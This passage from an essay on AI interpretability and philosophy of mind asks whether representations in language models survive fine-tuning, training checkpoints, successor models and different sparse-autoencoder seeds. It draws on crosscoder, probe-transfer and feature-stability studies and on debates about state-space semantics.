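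Here $F$ is the fine-tuned model and $N$ is the set of non-shared latents. Only these latents can reduce this term, which they do by predicting the difference between the two models' activations. To make such differences more common in the data, Kassem and colleagues included replies from both models to the same general pool of prompts and ran each reply through both models.

The Delta-Crosscoder paper tested its method on ten fine-tuned models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each model, the evaluation covered the three non-shared latents with the most unequal vectors. A method succeeded if steering with at least one of the latents it found changed the relevant behaviour and the texts that most activated that latent made sense. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, compared with six for a crosscoder that only set aside some latents as shared and four for a BatchTopK crosscoder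 with a limit of 400.

A method that looks for small differences might also find them where there are none. When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a Llama model, each latent's two vectors were almost equally long. Their version of the length ratio, which is also 0.5 when the lengths are equal, stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This rules out the simplest kind of false positive. But identical models have identical activations on the same text, so there were no differences to predict. A harder test would use two models that differ because of fine-tuning unrelated to the behaviour in question.

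The experiments on the base models bear more directly on survival. One fine-tuned model had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The base model rejected this claim, but when Kassem and colleagues steered the model with the latent's vector, it accepted the claim. Steering with a latent from models trained on narrowly harmful advice also made the base models misbehave in ways they normally didn't. Kassem and colleagues conclude that this second latent's direction corresponds to a capability that was already present but inactive.

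I think this conclusion goes a little too far. The experiment shows that the base model's later layers respond to the vector much as the fine-tuned model's do, but not that the base model ever produces the vector. Fine-tuning could have added a new way of writing along a direction that later layers could already read. A third experiment suggests that the match isn't always so close. Steering with a latent from a model trained to prefer cats made the base model talk about dogs and dolphins as well.

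### One dictionary for many fine-tuned models

A researcher can avoid comparing dictionaries by using a single fixed one. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) used sparse autoencoders that others had trained on the original models to study why fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts makes models forget familiar ones. They fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on question-and-answer sets in which 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent of the facts were unknown to the original model. They also varied the length of training.

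For each latent, they tested whether its average activation rose or fell steadily as the share of unknown facts increased. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 random resamplings of the evaluation questions and kept a latent only if its change ranked among the 1,000 largest consistent changes every time. This left between 160 and 713 latents, or 0.5 to 2.2 per cent of the dictionary, depending on the model and the direction of change.

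The seven mixtures produced seven separate models, and the different training lengths were also separate runs. All of these models descend from the same model, but none is an earlier stage of another. The steady trend across them therefore shows how the outcome depends on the training data, but not whether a latent changed steadily during any single run.

A fixed dictionary also can't distinguish a component that has weakened from one that has rotated. Suppose a component of length 4 lies along a latent's reading vector. The latent will read 2 whether fine-tuning halves the component's length or rotates the component by 60 degrees without changing its length.

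Steering provides some evidence that the old directions still affect the models' answers. After training on unknown facts only, the Llama model answered 17.8 per cent of the development questions correctly, compared with 33.3 per cent after training on known facts only. One latent associated with geographic locations had become less active, and adding its vector raised accuracy from 17.8 to 21.7 per cent. Across the three models and their best latents, 72 to 87 per cent of the recovered answers were ones that the model trained on known facts also got right. The fine-tuned models had therefore kept some knowledge that they were failing to retrieve, and the original vector could help them retrieve it.

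Steering did not simply restore the old representation. The best result for Llama, 23.8 per cent, came from further suppressing a latent that fine-tuning had already made less active. The other successful interventions pushed the latents well beyond their levels in the model trained on known facts. Dimakopoulos and colleagues accept that these directions may influence retrieval without being the mechanism of forgetting.

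### Lineages across checkpoints

To study descent, researchers need checkpoints from several stages of the same training run. In *Features have life history*, Stecher and colleagues followed latents through the pre-training of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters. They used seven checkpoints from step 0 to step 143,000 and trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each of four layers at each checkpoint. They then paired the latents of consecutive checkpoints one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total correlation between activations and discarding pairs with a correlation below 0.5. They count a latent as born if it has no match at the previous checkpoint and as dead if it has none at the next, and they call an unbroken chain of matches a lineage.

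Broad latents, which are active on many different text tokens, lasted much longer than narrow ones. In the smaller model, 43 per cent of the broadest quarter of latents at step 1,000 had a lineage that reached the final checkpoint, compared with 0.6 per cent of the narrowest quarter. In the larger model, the figures were 38 and 0.4 per cent. The method probably accounts for part of this gap. A latent counts as alive only if it is active on at least 0.5 per cent of the sample (100 of 20,000 positions), so a narrow latent can stop counting as alive after a slight fall in activity.

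A lineage can also end without the model losing anything useful. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active latents in the smaller model's last layer fell from 612 to 39, while the model's predictions kept improving. Stecher and colleagues found that the activations there had collapsed into a few dimensions, which the autoencoder could no longer describe well. In other layers, a lineage may break because two separately trained autoencoders divided similar activations differently.

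Some lineages lasted for most of training. Stecher and colleagues found that 51 in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one were stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Removing the 51 together raised the smaller model's prediction error by 0.90 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), from a normal level of about 2.9. Removing 49 comparable latents with shorter histories raised it by 0.57 nats. The uncertainty ranges for these two increases overlap, but the difference was clearer in the larger model, where removing the long-lasting lineages raised the error by 0.52 nats, compared with 0.14 for the shorter-lived latents.

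In the smaller model, almost all of the effect of removing the long-lived latents came from 19 that had unclear labels or were active on fragments such as encoding errors. Removing the 32 that were easier to interpret had no measurable effect. The study is therefore better evidence that low-level text processing persists than that a recognisable concept such as truth does.

About a third of the long-lived latents present at step 1,000 were already weakly active at step 0, when the weights were random. Shea's objection to finding content in the units of a random network also applies to these latents at step 0. A lineage can apparently begin with a state that represents nothing. If so, descent from an earlier state doesn't guarantee that the content is the same, or that the earlier state had any.

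Other methods avoid matching. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) trains one crosscoder on snapshots from different stages of pre-training, so each latent has the same index throughout. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with an autoencoder trained on the model before fine-tuning, then fine-tune the autoencoder too. Each new latent is identified with the old latent at the same index, but it could still come to describe a different state of the model.

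### Why a chain of matches is not identity

Changes can add up across checkpoints, as they can across layers, so the first and last latents in a lineage may have little in common even if every link is a match. Suppose that a sample contains equal amounts of French, Spanish and German text, and a latent has these activations at three checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | French | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|
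| First | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first and second rows have a correlation of 0.5, as do the second and third. Both pairs pass, so the three latents can form one lineage. But that lineage starts with a latent for French and ends with one for Spanish, and the correlation between the first and third rows is −0.5.

The lowest possible value is −0.5. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations after subtracting each list's average, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Two turns of 60 degrees in the same plane and the same direction make 120 degrees, whose cosine is −0.5.

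A stricter threshold only delays the problem. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to about 18.2 degrees, so five such turns in one plane, all in the same direction, add up to 91 degrees, slightly more than a right angle. If each turn goes in a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones, the cosines multiply, and five turns leave a cosine of $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$. How far a representation has drifted therefore depends on whether successive changes go the same way, which can't be determined from the cosine at each link.

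Comparing the two ends of a chain directly avoids this problem. Stecher and colleagues did this when they found that activation patterns settle early, so their long-lived lineages didn't drift as in the French and Spanish example. The survival rates, however, count unbroken chains, some of which could have drifted.

### Reusing an old vector

A developer may care less about a representation's history than about whether a probe or steering vector made for an earlier version of a model still works. Du and colleagues tested this by applying a base model's truth probe and steering vectors to its fine-tuned version. The truth direction transferred well, but the refusal direction mostly didn't.

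On the statements tested, the old truth direction still separates true from false and still shifts the tuned model's answers as expected. This could happen even if the model's truth direction has changed. For example, the base model might represent truth along (1, 0) and the tuned model along (0.8, 0.6), a turn of about 37 degrees. If nothing else varies along the first coordinate, the old probe gives 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, so it classifies them all correctly.

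Successful transfer also doesn't establish that the tuned model's representation came from the original one. If fine-tuning had erased the truth direction and then produced a similar one, the old probe would work just as well. Kassem and colleagues' experiments raise a further problem for steering, because a model may respond to a vector that it doesn't normally produce. A probe and a steering vector that both transfer are better evidence than either alone, because the probe shows that the tuned model still produces the component and steering shows that later layers still respond to it.

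Reuse failed when Stecher and colleagues replaced the decoder vectors of the 51 long-lived latents in the final smaller model with those of their ancestors at step 1,000, leaving everything else unchanged. This raised the prediction error by 0.96 nats, slightly more than removing the latents altogether. The activation patterns had hardly changed since step 1,000, but the old vectors were useless in the final model. The representations therefore survived if they are identified by when they were active, but not if their old vectors must still work for steering.

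A probe that works after one round of fine-tuning may still fail after the next. If each round turns the truth direction by the same 18.2 degrees in one plane, the old probe's reading falls over five rounds from 1 to 0.95, 0.81, 0.58, 0.30 and about −0.02. A developer should test the original probe after each round, or retrain it, because comparing each version only with its predecessor would give a cosine of 0.95 every time.

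### Should descent count as sameness?

Neuroscientists face a similar question about drift in the brain. Some cells in a mouse's hippocampus are active when the animal is in a particular place. Over days, the cells that respond to a given place change, even when the surroundings and the animal's behaviour do not. The content appears to stay the same while the cells that represent it change, much as Stecher and colleagues' latents kept their activation patterns while their vectors changed direction.

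One response to drift is to give up the idea that memories depend on stable traces. The philosopher Sarah Robins defended stable traces in 2020 against the view that constant neural change has made them obsolete. Descent clearly matters for memory. Someone who imagines a childhood party and happens to get every detail right isn't remembering it unless the image derives from the party.

Some questions about language models are historical in the same way. If a model gives harmful advice after fine-tuning, the developer may want to know whether the new data created the behaviour or made use of something from pre-training, and can only find out by tracing descent. But descent is a poor criterion for sameness of vehicle. Vehicles are supposed to explain how a model processes its inputs now, which depends on its current weights, however it acquired them. So I think the French latent and the Spanish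 latent are different representations, even though they belong to one lineage.

Descent is also easier to test in a language model than in a brain, because researchers can rerun training and save more checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues' later checkpoints are up to 40,000 steps apart, long enough for one state to vanish and another to replace it. If the change was continuous, the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints should approach 1 as the gaps shrink. If it stays near 0.5 even between checkpoints a few steps apart, either the match has linked two different states or the autoencoders differ. Fine-tuning a single autoencoder from one checkpoint to the next, as Bricken and colleagues do between stages, would make the second explanation less likely.

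## Can separately trained models share a representation?

Suppose the developer replaces the model with a successor trained from scratch. The successor starts from random weights, so none of its directions developed from a direction in the old model. The two models also don't share a coordinate system. The old truth probe is a list of 4,096 numbers, so the developer can't apply it if the successor's activations have 5,120. If the sizes match, she can apply it, but the result will probably be meaningless, because the seventeenth number in one model's activations has no particular connection with the seventeenth in the other's.

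Philosophers argued in the 1990s about whether such networks could still share a representation. They were mainly interested in the same problem in people. No two brains have the same wiring, yet two people can both think that snow is white.

### Positions in a state space

Paul Churchland proposed that the content of a state is its position in a space of possible activations. In his early version, each axis stands for a property. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, discuss his example of a space for faces. A face's position along one axis might represent the width of its nose. Faces that look alike lie close together in the space.

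Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore had objected in 1992 that "similar position" makes sense only within a single space. Before we can compare two people's concepts, we have to know that their spaces have the same axes, and two axes are the same only if they stand for the same property. Churchland's theory therefore presupposes the sameness of content that it was meant to explain. In one of their later examples, one person has a view about how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara and another has never heard of Guadalajara, so the first person's space has an axis that the second person's lacks. The theory gives no way to work out how similar their concepts of Nebraska are.

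Churchland then gave up labelled axes and based content on relative positions, a change that Townsend (2023) traces in detail in *Representation in Neural Networks*. On the revised view, averaging a network's activations for each category it has learned gives one point, or prototype, per category. Lines between the prototypes form a solid shape. Two networks represent the categories in the same way if we can rotate one shape to match the other. Churchland expected that the shapes would usually match in only one way, so we wouldn't need common axes to compare them.

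### Comparing distances

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, offered a way to measure the match. Run the same inputs through networks $A$ and $B$, and let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the hidden-layer activations for input $i$. For every pair of inputs, compute

$$d^A_{ij} = \lVert a_i - a_j \rVert \quad \text{and} \quad d^B_{ij} = \lVert b_i - b_j \rVert$$

and then correlate the two lists of distances. The networks can have different numbers of units, and the score stays the same if we rotate, reflect, shift or uniformly rescale either space.

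Laakso and Cottrell tested the measure on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the samples in four different encodings, which Laakso and Cottrell liken to the sense organs of different species. With three hidden units, networks that used the same encoding but different starting weights had correlations above 0.87. In a second experiment, networks with 3 to 10 hidden units had an average correlation of 0.93 with networks of other sizes that used the same encoding. The hidden layers did more than copy their inputs, since the distances between their activations correlated with the input distances at only 0.23 for one encoding and 0.33 for the other.

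The evidence about different "species" is weaker. Three of the encodings were versions of the same light measurements, and their input distances were already correlated, almost perfectly in one case. The fourth encoding, the sample's number in a list sorted by colour, had almost nothing in common with the others, so it is the harder test. In the second experiment, the correlation between networks trained on list numbers and those trained on light measurements was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training.

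### Fodor and Lepore's reply

Fodor and Lepore replied that this method compares brain states rather than their contents. The axes of a neural space are neurons, while those of a semantic space are properties. Matching shapes may explain how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states. But Churchland also needed to show that states similar in this way have similar contents, and Fodor and Lepore thought he had no argument for that.

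They imagine someone whose concept of a rock involves only hardness, colour and weight. A second person agrees about all three but also has an axis for being animate, and thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. The first space fits inside the second, yet their concepts of a rock hardly seem similar. This example counts against Churchland's suggestion that we can compare two spaces by finding the smaller one inside the larger. It is weaker against Laakso and Cottrell, who compare distances in the full spaces, because the extra axis would change those distances.

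Fodor and Lepore also point out that things are always similar in some respect, and that it matters which. A landscape with a tiger in it may be very similar to one without. Similarly, two networks could match on nearly all distances but differ on the few that matter for some task, and a correlation of 0.93 wouldn't show which those were.

### The same shape with different contents

A simple example shows why the shape alone doesn't fix content. Suppose that two models each represent three things with the same three points, but assign them differently:

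| Point | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | cat | dog |
| (3, 0) | dog | car |
| (0, 4) | car | cat |

In each model, the representations of three words form a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5. Because the sides all differ, the triangles line up in only one way, as Churchland expected. But this unique match is wrong, because it pairs the first model's "cat" with the second model's "dog".

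Laakso and Cottrell avoid this mistake because they label each point with the input that produced it. The distances for cat–dog, cat–car and dog–car are 3, 4 and 5 in the first model and 4, 5 and 3 in the second. Their correlation is −0.5, so the measure detects the difference. However, the labels come from the causal link between inputs and activations, not from the geometry. Fodor and Lepore had already asked why causal links to the world, if they give the axes their content, shouldn't also give every concept its content. If they did, positions would no longer be needed.

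Even with labels, two models can have identical distances between inputs while representing different things. Suppose one model represents whether a statement is true, and another represents only whether the city and country in it belong together. We test both on "Paris is in France", "Rome is in Italy", "Paris is in Italy" and "Rome is in France". Both models put the two true statements at 1 and the two false ones at −1, so their distances have a correlation of 1. If we add "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is not in Italy", the first model puts these at −1 and 1, the second puts them at 1 and −1, and the correlation over all six statements falls to about −0.11. How strongly a high correlation supports the claim that two models represent the same thing therefore depends on the inputs tested.

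Real arrangements can still be distinctive enough to be useful. Townsend describes an experiment in which Raizada and Connolly used brain scans of people looking at eight kinds of stimulus. They treated one person's scans as unlabelled, tried every possible assignment of the eight labels, and chose the one whose pattern of similarities best matched the other people's. This gave the right label in 44 of 48 cases. The other people's scans were already labelled, so the geometry only transferred existing labels from one brain to another.

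Shea presented his clusters as a development of Churchland's theory, but his condition for matching them is much weaker. In his 2007 version, as Townsend explains, a cluster in one network corresponds to a cluster in another if the same inputs activate both, wherever the other clusters lie. Two networks can therefore share one cluster and no others, so the person who has never heard of Guadalajara can still share a representation of Nebraska with someone who has. In the triangle example, Shea's rule correctly pairs "cat" with "cat".

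In 2003, Garzón objected to Laakso and Cottrell that people learn the same concept from different examples, so there may be no common inputs to compare. Townsend answers that we can compare prototypes instead, since two networks can each have an average activation for "red" without having seen the same red samples. But then we have to know that both categories are "red", which brings back part of the original problem. The objection is less serious for language models, because researchers can give both models the same text.

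I think Laakso and Cottrell answered the objection about different numbers of dimensions. But the distinction between neural and semantic spaces still holds, because similar geometry is evidence of similar content only when something else links the geometry to the world, such as what causes the states or how the network uses them.

### Which account do small networks support?

Townsend trained several hundred small networks to compare three accounts of content. On Shea's account, content belongs to clusters. Azhar assigns it to regions of activation space that lead to a particular output, and gives each region the content of the input class it shares the most information with. O'Brien and Opie, who supervised Townsend's thesis, hold that content depends on a resemblance between the arrangement of activations and the structure of what they represent.

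The results for faces pose a problem for the resemblance account. Townsend trained networks to recognise 10 people in one set of photographs and 15 in another. With 80 hidden units, different networks arranged the people similarly, with a correlation of about 0.8 between their prototype distances. With 5 to 25 hidden units, this correlation fell to 0.07, although the networks still recognised the faces accurately. Laakso and Cottrell's original measure, which includes every photograph, remained at 0.83 and 0.74 for the two sets.

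The original measure stays high because it mixes distances within a category with distances between categories. Townsend's first set, for example, has eight photographs of each of 10 people. Suppose both networks place all the photographs of one person at the same point, and the distances between people average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Even if those distances are unrelated across the two networks, the overall correlation is about 0.80, because both networks keep each person's photographs together. The high correlations for colours could partly have the same cause.

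Townsend trained 660 networks to classify the hue, lightness or saturation of colour samples. Networks trained on the same task arranged the samples similarly, in a way that matched the structure of human colour judgements, while networks trained on different tasks arranged them differently. He concludes that resemblance explains these networks more fully than clusters or shared information do.

This shows that the resemblance exists, but not that it determines content. The small face networks represented the people well enough to recognise them without sharing an arrangement, as Shea and Azhar would predict. Townsend also describes some of the structure in the colour networks as unexploited. On Yetman's conditions, or Mallory's account of distances, such structure isn't part of what the network represents. To show that the arrangement matters, we would have to change the distances between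 clusters while keeping each cluster in the region that produces its usual output, and see whether anything else goes wrong.

### Do language models converge on one geometry?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that large models trained on broad data converge towards a shared statistical model of the world, whatever their architecture. If they are right, a successor trained from scratch should arrange its activations much as its predecessor did.

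*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, first released in August 2026, tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters. It used three measures. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall pattern of similarities among activations, much as Laakso and Cottrell compared distances. Procrustes analysis finds the rotation that best fits one set of activations to another. The third measure finds each item's nearest neighbours in both models and calculates how many they have in common. For the middle layers of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, the results were:

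| Measure | Before training (random weights) | After training |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Procrustes | 0.95 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

By the first two measures, training made the models much less alike. The paper attributes this to a few very large coordinates that dominate both measures in trained models, and relies on comparing nearest neighbours instead. This choice is reasonable, but it came after the results, and it changes what the models are supposed to share. The same words can be closest to "doctor" in two models even if the distances between words differ.

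The shared structure may also have little to do with meaning. Pairs of words on related topics were reliably close together in Qwen2 and Mistral, but less consistently so in the other two models. Mistral was the only model in which pairs of synonyms were reliably close at every tested layer. This suggests that the models' representations partly reflect which words occur together in their training text. Models trained on similar text could share that structure without representing meaning in the same way.

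These results support only a modest version of the hypothesis, in which trained models share some local neighbourhoods. They give no reason to expect a common geometry that would let the developer carry over her truth probe unchanged. But they can't refute the hypothesis, because it concerns larger models and the word test used only 24 pairs.

### Moving a state into another model

The same paper trained a small network to map middle-layer activations from one model to another. For each of 20 new questions, it checked whether the mapped activation was closer to the target model's activation for that question than to its activations for the other 19. It was closer for 9 or 10 questions in each of three pairings of Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral, where guessing would get one right. From Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, which reads text in both directions, the map did no better than guessing.

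It then inserted the mapped activations while the target model answered a blank prompt, and checked whether the resulting text resembled the original question more than the other 19. From Qwen2 to Phi-3, the text did in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the inserted activation came from a different question. Both transfers into Mistral failed, although the maps into Mistral had done at least as well in the earlier test. The one successful transfer is weak evidence, because the 30 trials were three repetitions of 10 questions, so they weren't fully independent, and the result only just reached statistical significance. AI agents also wrote the code, ran the analysis and drafted the paper under one researcher's direction.

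Even the successful transfers rarely produced a correct answer. After receiving the state for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle, and a question about bicycle wheels led to text about animals' legs. The paper concludes that the transfers moved a state between models but did not preserve its meaning.

I think this description is nearly backwards. The map replaced Qwen2's vector with a different vector in a space with different coordinates, much as a translator replaces "Schnee" with "snow". It preserved some information about the topic, but not the vector itself. The two vectors could still count as the same vehicle if both models used them in the same way, but the odd answers give little reason to think they do.

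### Crosscoders for unrelated models

A crosscoder seems well suited to models with no common coordinates, because each latent has one activation but a separate decoder vector for each model. Crosscoders are usually biased towards shared latents. To counter this, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved part of the dictionary for each model and prevented those latents from contributing to the other model's activations.

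In the main comparison of Llama and Qwen models with 8 billion parameters each, the researchers reserved 5 per cent of the dictionary for exclusive latents. The number of exclusive latents was therefore a design choice and doesn't measure how much the models differ. In artificial data with known answers, reserving places helped the crosscoder find more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it assigned to one model.

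Their best evidence for a shared representation comes from a steering experiment, not from counting. They took a steering vector that makes Llama sycophantic, found the shared latents whose Llama vectors were most similar to it, and averaged those latents' Qwen vectors, giving more weight to closer matches. The resulting vector made Qwen sycophantic in a similar way. They had found the original vector without a crosscoder, and its cosine similarity with every latent was at most 0.38, so they weren't just testing a latent that the crosscoder had already matched.

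Jiralerspong and Bricken also found latents that seemed to belong to only one model, such as one in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Steering with it changed how Qwen discussed Tiananmen Square, but a version translated into Llama's coordinates by a learned linear map had almost no effect. They note that Llama may still have the concept. They claim only that no direction in Llama corresponds to Qwen's under such a map, which is a claim about representational vehicles rather than content.

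Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared a small ordinary ("dense") transformer with a small mixture-of-experts transformer, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. They had trained both on the same text. Using a crosscoder, they found 18,940 latents shared by both models (about 82 per cent of the total), 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture of experts.

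That percentage depends on the cut-off for counting a latent as shared. Chaudhari and colleagues required a length ratio $\Delta$ between 0.3 and 0.7, which allows one vector to be as little as 60 per cent as long as the other. Minder and colleagues used a range of 0.4 to 0.6, which requires the shorter vector to be at least 80 per cent as long as the other. Chaudhari and colleagues did not find that the latents fell into three separate groups, which would have made the choice of cut-off matter less.

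They also designated a set of the crosscoder's latents as shared and gave each of these a single decoder vector for both models. The two models' vectors for these latents therefore necessarily had a cosine similarity of about 1. Among the other latents that passed the cut-off, the similarity was generally not high, and for some it was about −1.

Cosine similarity is a poor test for models without common coordinates. Even a representation that both models share would probably have unrelated vectors in the two models, so there is little reason to give it a single vector. Values near −1 are harder to explain, since unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost never opposite. Steering both models with the paired vectors, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did, would be a better test of whether the latents have the same function.

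A developer who has labelled statements can train a new probe to detect truth in the successor, so she doesn't need any of these methods for that. A map between the models is more useful for a steering vector or latent that she can't easily find again from labelled examples. She could fit the map on texts that both models have processed, hold out some kinds of text for testing, and check whether the mapped vector changes the successor's behaviour in the same way as the original changed the old model's.

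## Do the matched units belong to the network or to the tool?

When a latent at one checkpoint has no match at the next, training may have changed the network, or the second autoencoder may have divided similar activations differently. Researchers can separate these explanations by repeating the analysis on the same checkpoint.

### Another random seed

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders from different seeds on the output of one feed-forward block in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Both had 32,768 latents and received the same activations in the same order. The researchers paired the latents one to one, first by decoder direction and then by encoder row. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings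 gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. By this test, 42 per cent of latents were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the figure was 30 per cent.

Among nine Pythia autoencoders trained with different seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Unmatched latents can still have clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description predicted its activity well, but its cosine similarity with its partner in the second autoencoder was only 0.10.

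These figures provide a baseline for the earlier comparisons. If a researcher trains separate autoencoders at two checkpoints and can match 42 per cent of the latents, the network may not have changed at all. A shared seed can instead raise the match rate. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in its public Gemma collection started from the same seed. The matches that Balagansky and colleagues found between layers of Gemma 2 therefore probably depend in part on the shared seed.

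Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent recurs. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the initial weights. For latent $i$ in one autoencoder, with decoder direction $d_i$, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a similar direction:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos(d_i, d_j^{k}) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

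The average was about 0.75, but most latents were near one extreme or the other. Roughly half were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other autoencoders, and a tenth were unstable, recurring in at most 5 per cent. Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8 per cent, where it levelled off.

Unstable latents tended to respond to spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often responded to phrases or groups of related words. Removing unstable latents affected the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their lower activity. In GPT-2, the unstable share fell from 21.9 per cent at layer 4 to 3.1 per cent at layer 10. In Pythia, with the largest dictionary, it rose from 4.9 per cent at layer 4 to 46.8 per cent at layer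 7, then fell to 11.4 per cent at layer 10.

Stability also depends on how an autoencoder enforces sparsity. The main experiment allowed exactly 64 active latents per token. An older design, which penalises activity, produced only 0.3 per cent unstable latents at a similar sparsity. However, it accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 89 per cent in the main experiment. A researcher can therefore get more reproducible latents from the same network by accepting a less accurate description of its activations.

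### A larger dictionary

Changing the number of latents in a sparse autoencoder changes what they represent. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared GPT-2 autoencoders whose dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents. They inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured whether the reconstruction improved. Latents that resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary usually improved it. One of these was active on "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary was about 0.3. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest.

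Inserting a latent that did resemble an existing one usually made the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then represented the same thing twice. Some of the inserted latents were narrower versions of a single existing latent, but others combined several. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might use six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, so that only one is active for a blue square. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the nine, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

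Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into components that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. It used four components per latent on average, and these explained 55 per cent of the variation in the decoder directions. Many latents are therefore at least partly composite, though much of the variation remains unexplained.

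### Do matched latents have the same effect?

Latents with matching directions can still have different effects, so Li applied the equal-effect test to latents in image models and their matches in autoencoders trained from other seeds. The table shows how many high-cosine matches (above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder) also passed. Each setting had 2,560 pairs.

| Image model and layer | Pairs with high cosines | Of these, same effect | Same effect, as a share of all pairs |
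|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 512 | 304 (59%) | 11.9% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 1,301 | 1,035 (80%) | 40.5% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,338 | 1,057 (79%) | 41.3% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 2,016 | 1,790 (89%) | 69.9% |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison between layers because they use the same model and dictionary size. The high-cosine figures in the second row come from subtracting the weaker matches from the totals, and Li used that row's setting to develop the test. At layer 6, high-cosine matches were rarer and less likely to have the same effect. Depth may not be the only reason, because small differences have more opportunity to grow after a change at layer 6, which passes through six later layers, than after a change at layer 11, which passes through only one.

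When Li paired each latent with another latent's match, none of the 4,608 pairs passed. True matches therefore agree more than arbitrary pairs of latents from these dictionaries would. Even so, at DINOv2's layer 6, only 50 of 640 sampled latents had a match with the same effect in all four other autoencoders.

### Is finding a pattern again enough?

Shea's reasons for thinking that vehicles are real all require that the same vehicle can occur more than once. In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, the philosopher Caitlin Mace questions whether neuroscientists can establish this for brains.

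Her argument begins with a common scientific test of whether a pattern is real. A pattern that researchers find on different days, in different animals and with different instruments is less likely to be an artefact of any one method. But no two brains have the same neurons and connections, so researchers need to decide which similarities matter. The vehicle might be the set of active neurons, their connections, their firing rate or the exact timing of their firing, and there is no accepted theory of which it is.

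In practice, neuroscientists coarse-grain by averaging over groups of animals, smoothing out the timing of spikes, or treating any active cluster in a certain region as the same pattern. This lets them find the pattern again, but it may merge several vehicles into one or discard details that the brain uses. Mace concludes that coarse-graining is good scientific practice but can't show that the resulting patterns are the brain's own vehicles.

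She considers three possible solutions. Researchers could build a better instrument for detecting vehicles, but to check it they would already need to know which patterns are vehicles. They could measure vehicles indirectly, through some quantity that varies with them in a lawlike way, but confirming the law would also require already knowing the vehicles. Or they could manipulate a pattern and see what changes, but she objects that interventions in the brain are too coarse to isolate the cause. In a later post, *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Mace adds that experimenters can't hold the rest of a brain fixed while they change one part.

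This last objection doesn't apply to language models. A researcher can record every activation, run the same input again and change one component while leaving everything else at that layer as it was. Checking the instrument is also easier, because she can test an autoencoder on artificial data whose components she chose herself. Success on that data is only limited evidence that the autoencoder works on real activations, which may have a different structure.

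Researchers comparing language models still have to choose a measure of similarity. Paulo and Belrose had complete access to the activations, but their figure of 42 per cent depends on the threshold of 0.7 and on requiring the encoder and decoder to agree. A sparse autoencoder also coarse-grains the activations, because it keeps a few latents for each text token and discards the remaining variation. Complete recordings also don't settle whether the vehicle is a direction, a cluster or a larger region.

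Researchers can partly test whether the analysis creates the pattern by repeating it on a network with random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues did this with GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, so the stability in the trained model depends on something the model learned. Many latents from the random network still received descriptions that predicted their activity well, so a good description is much weaker evidence of learning than stability is.

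### Realism, pragmatism and content

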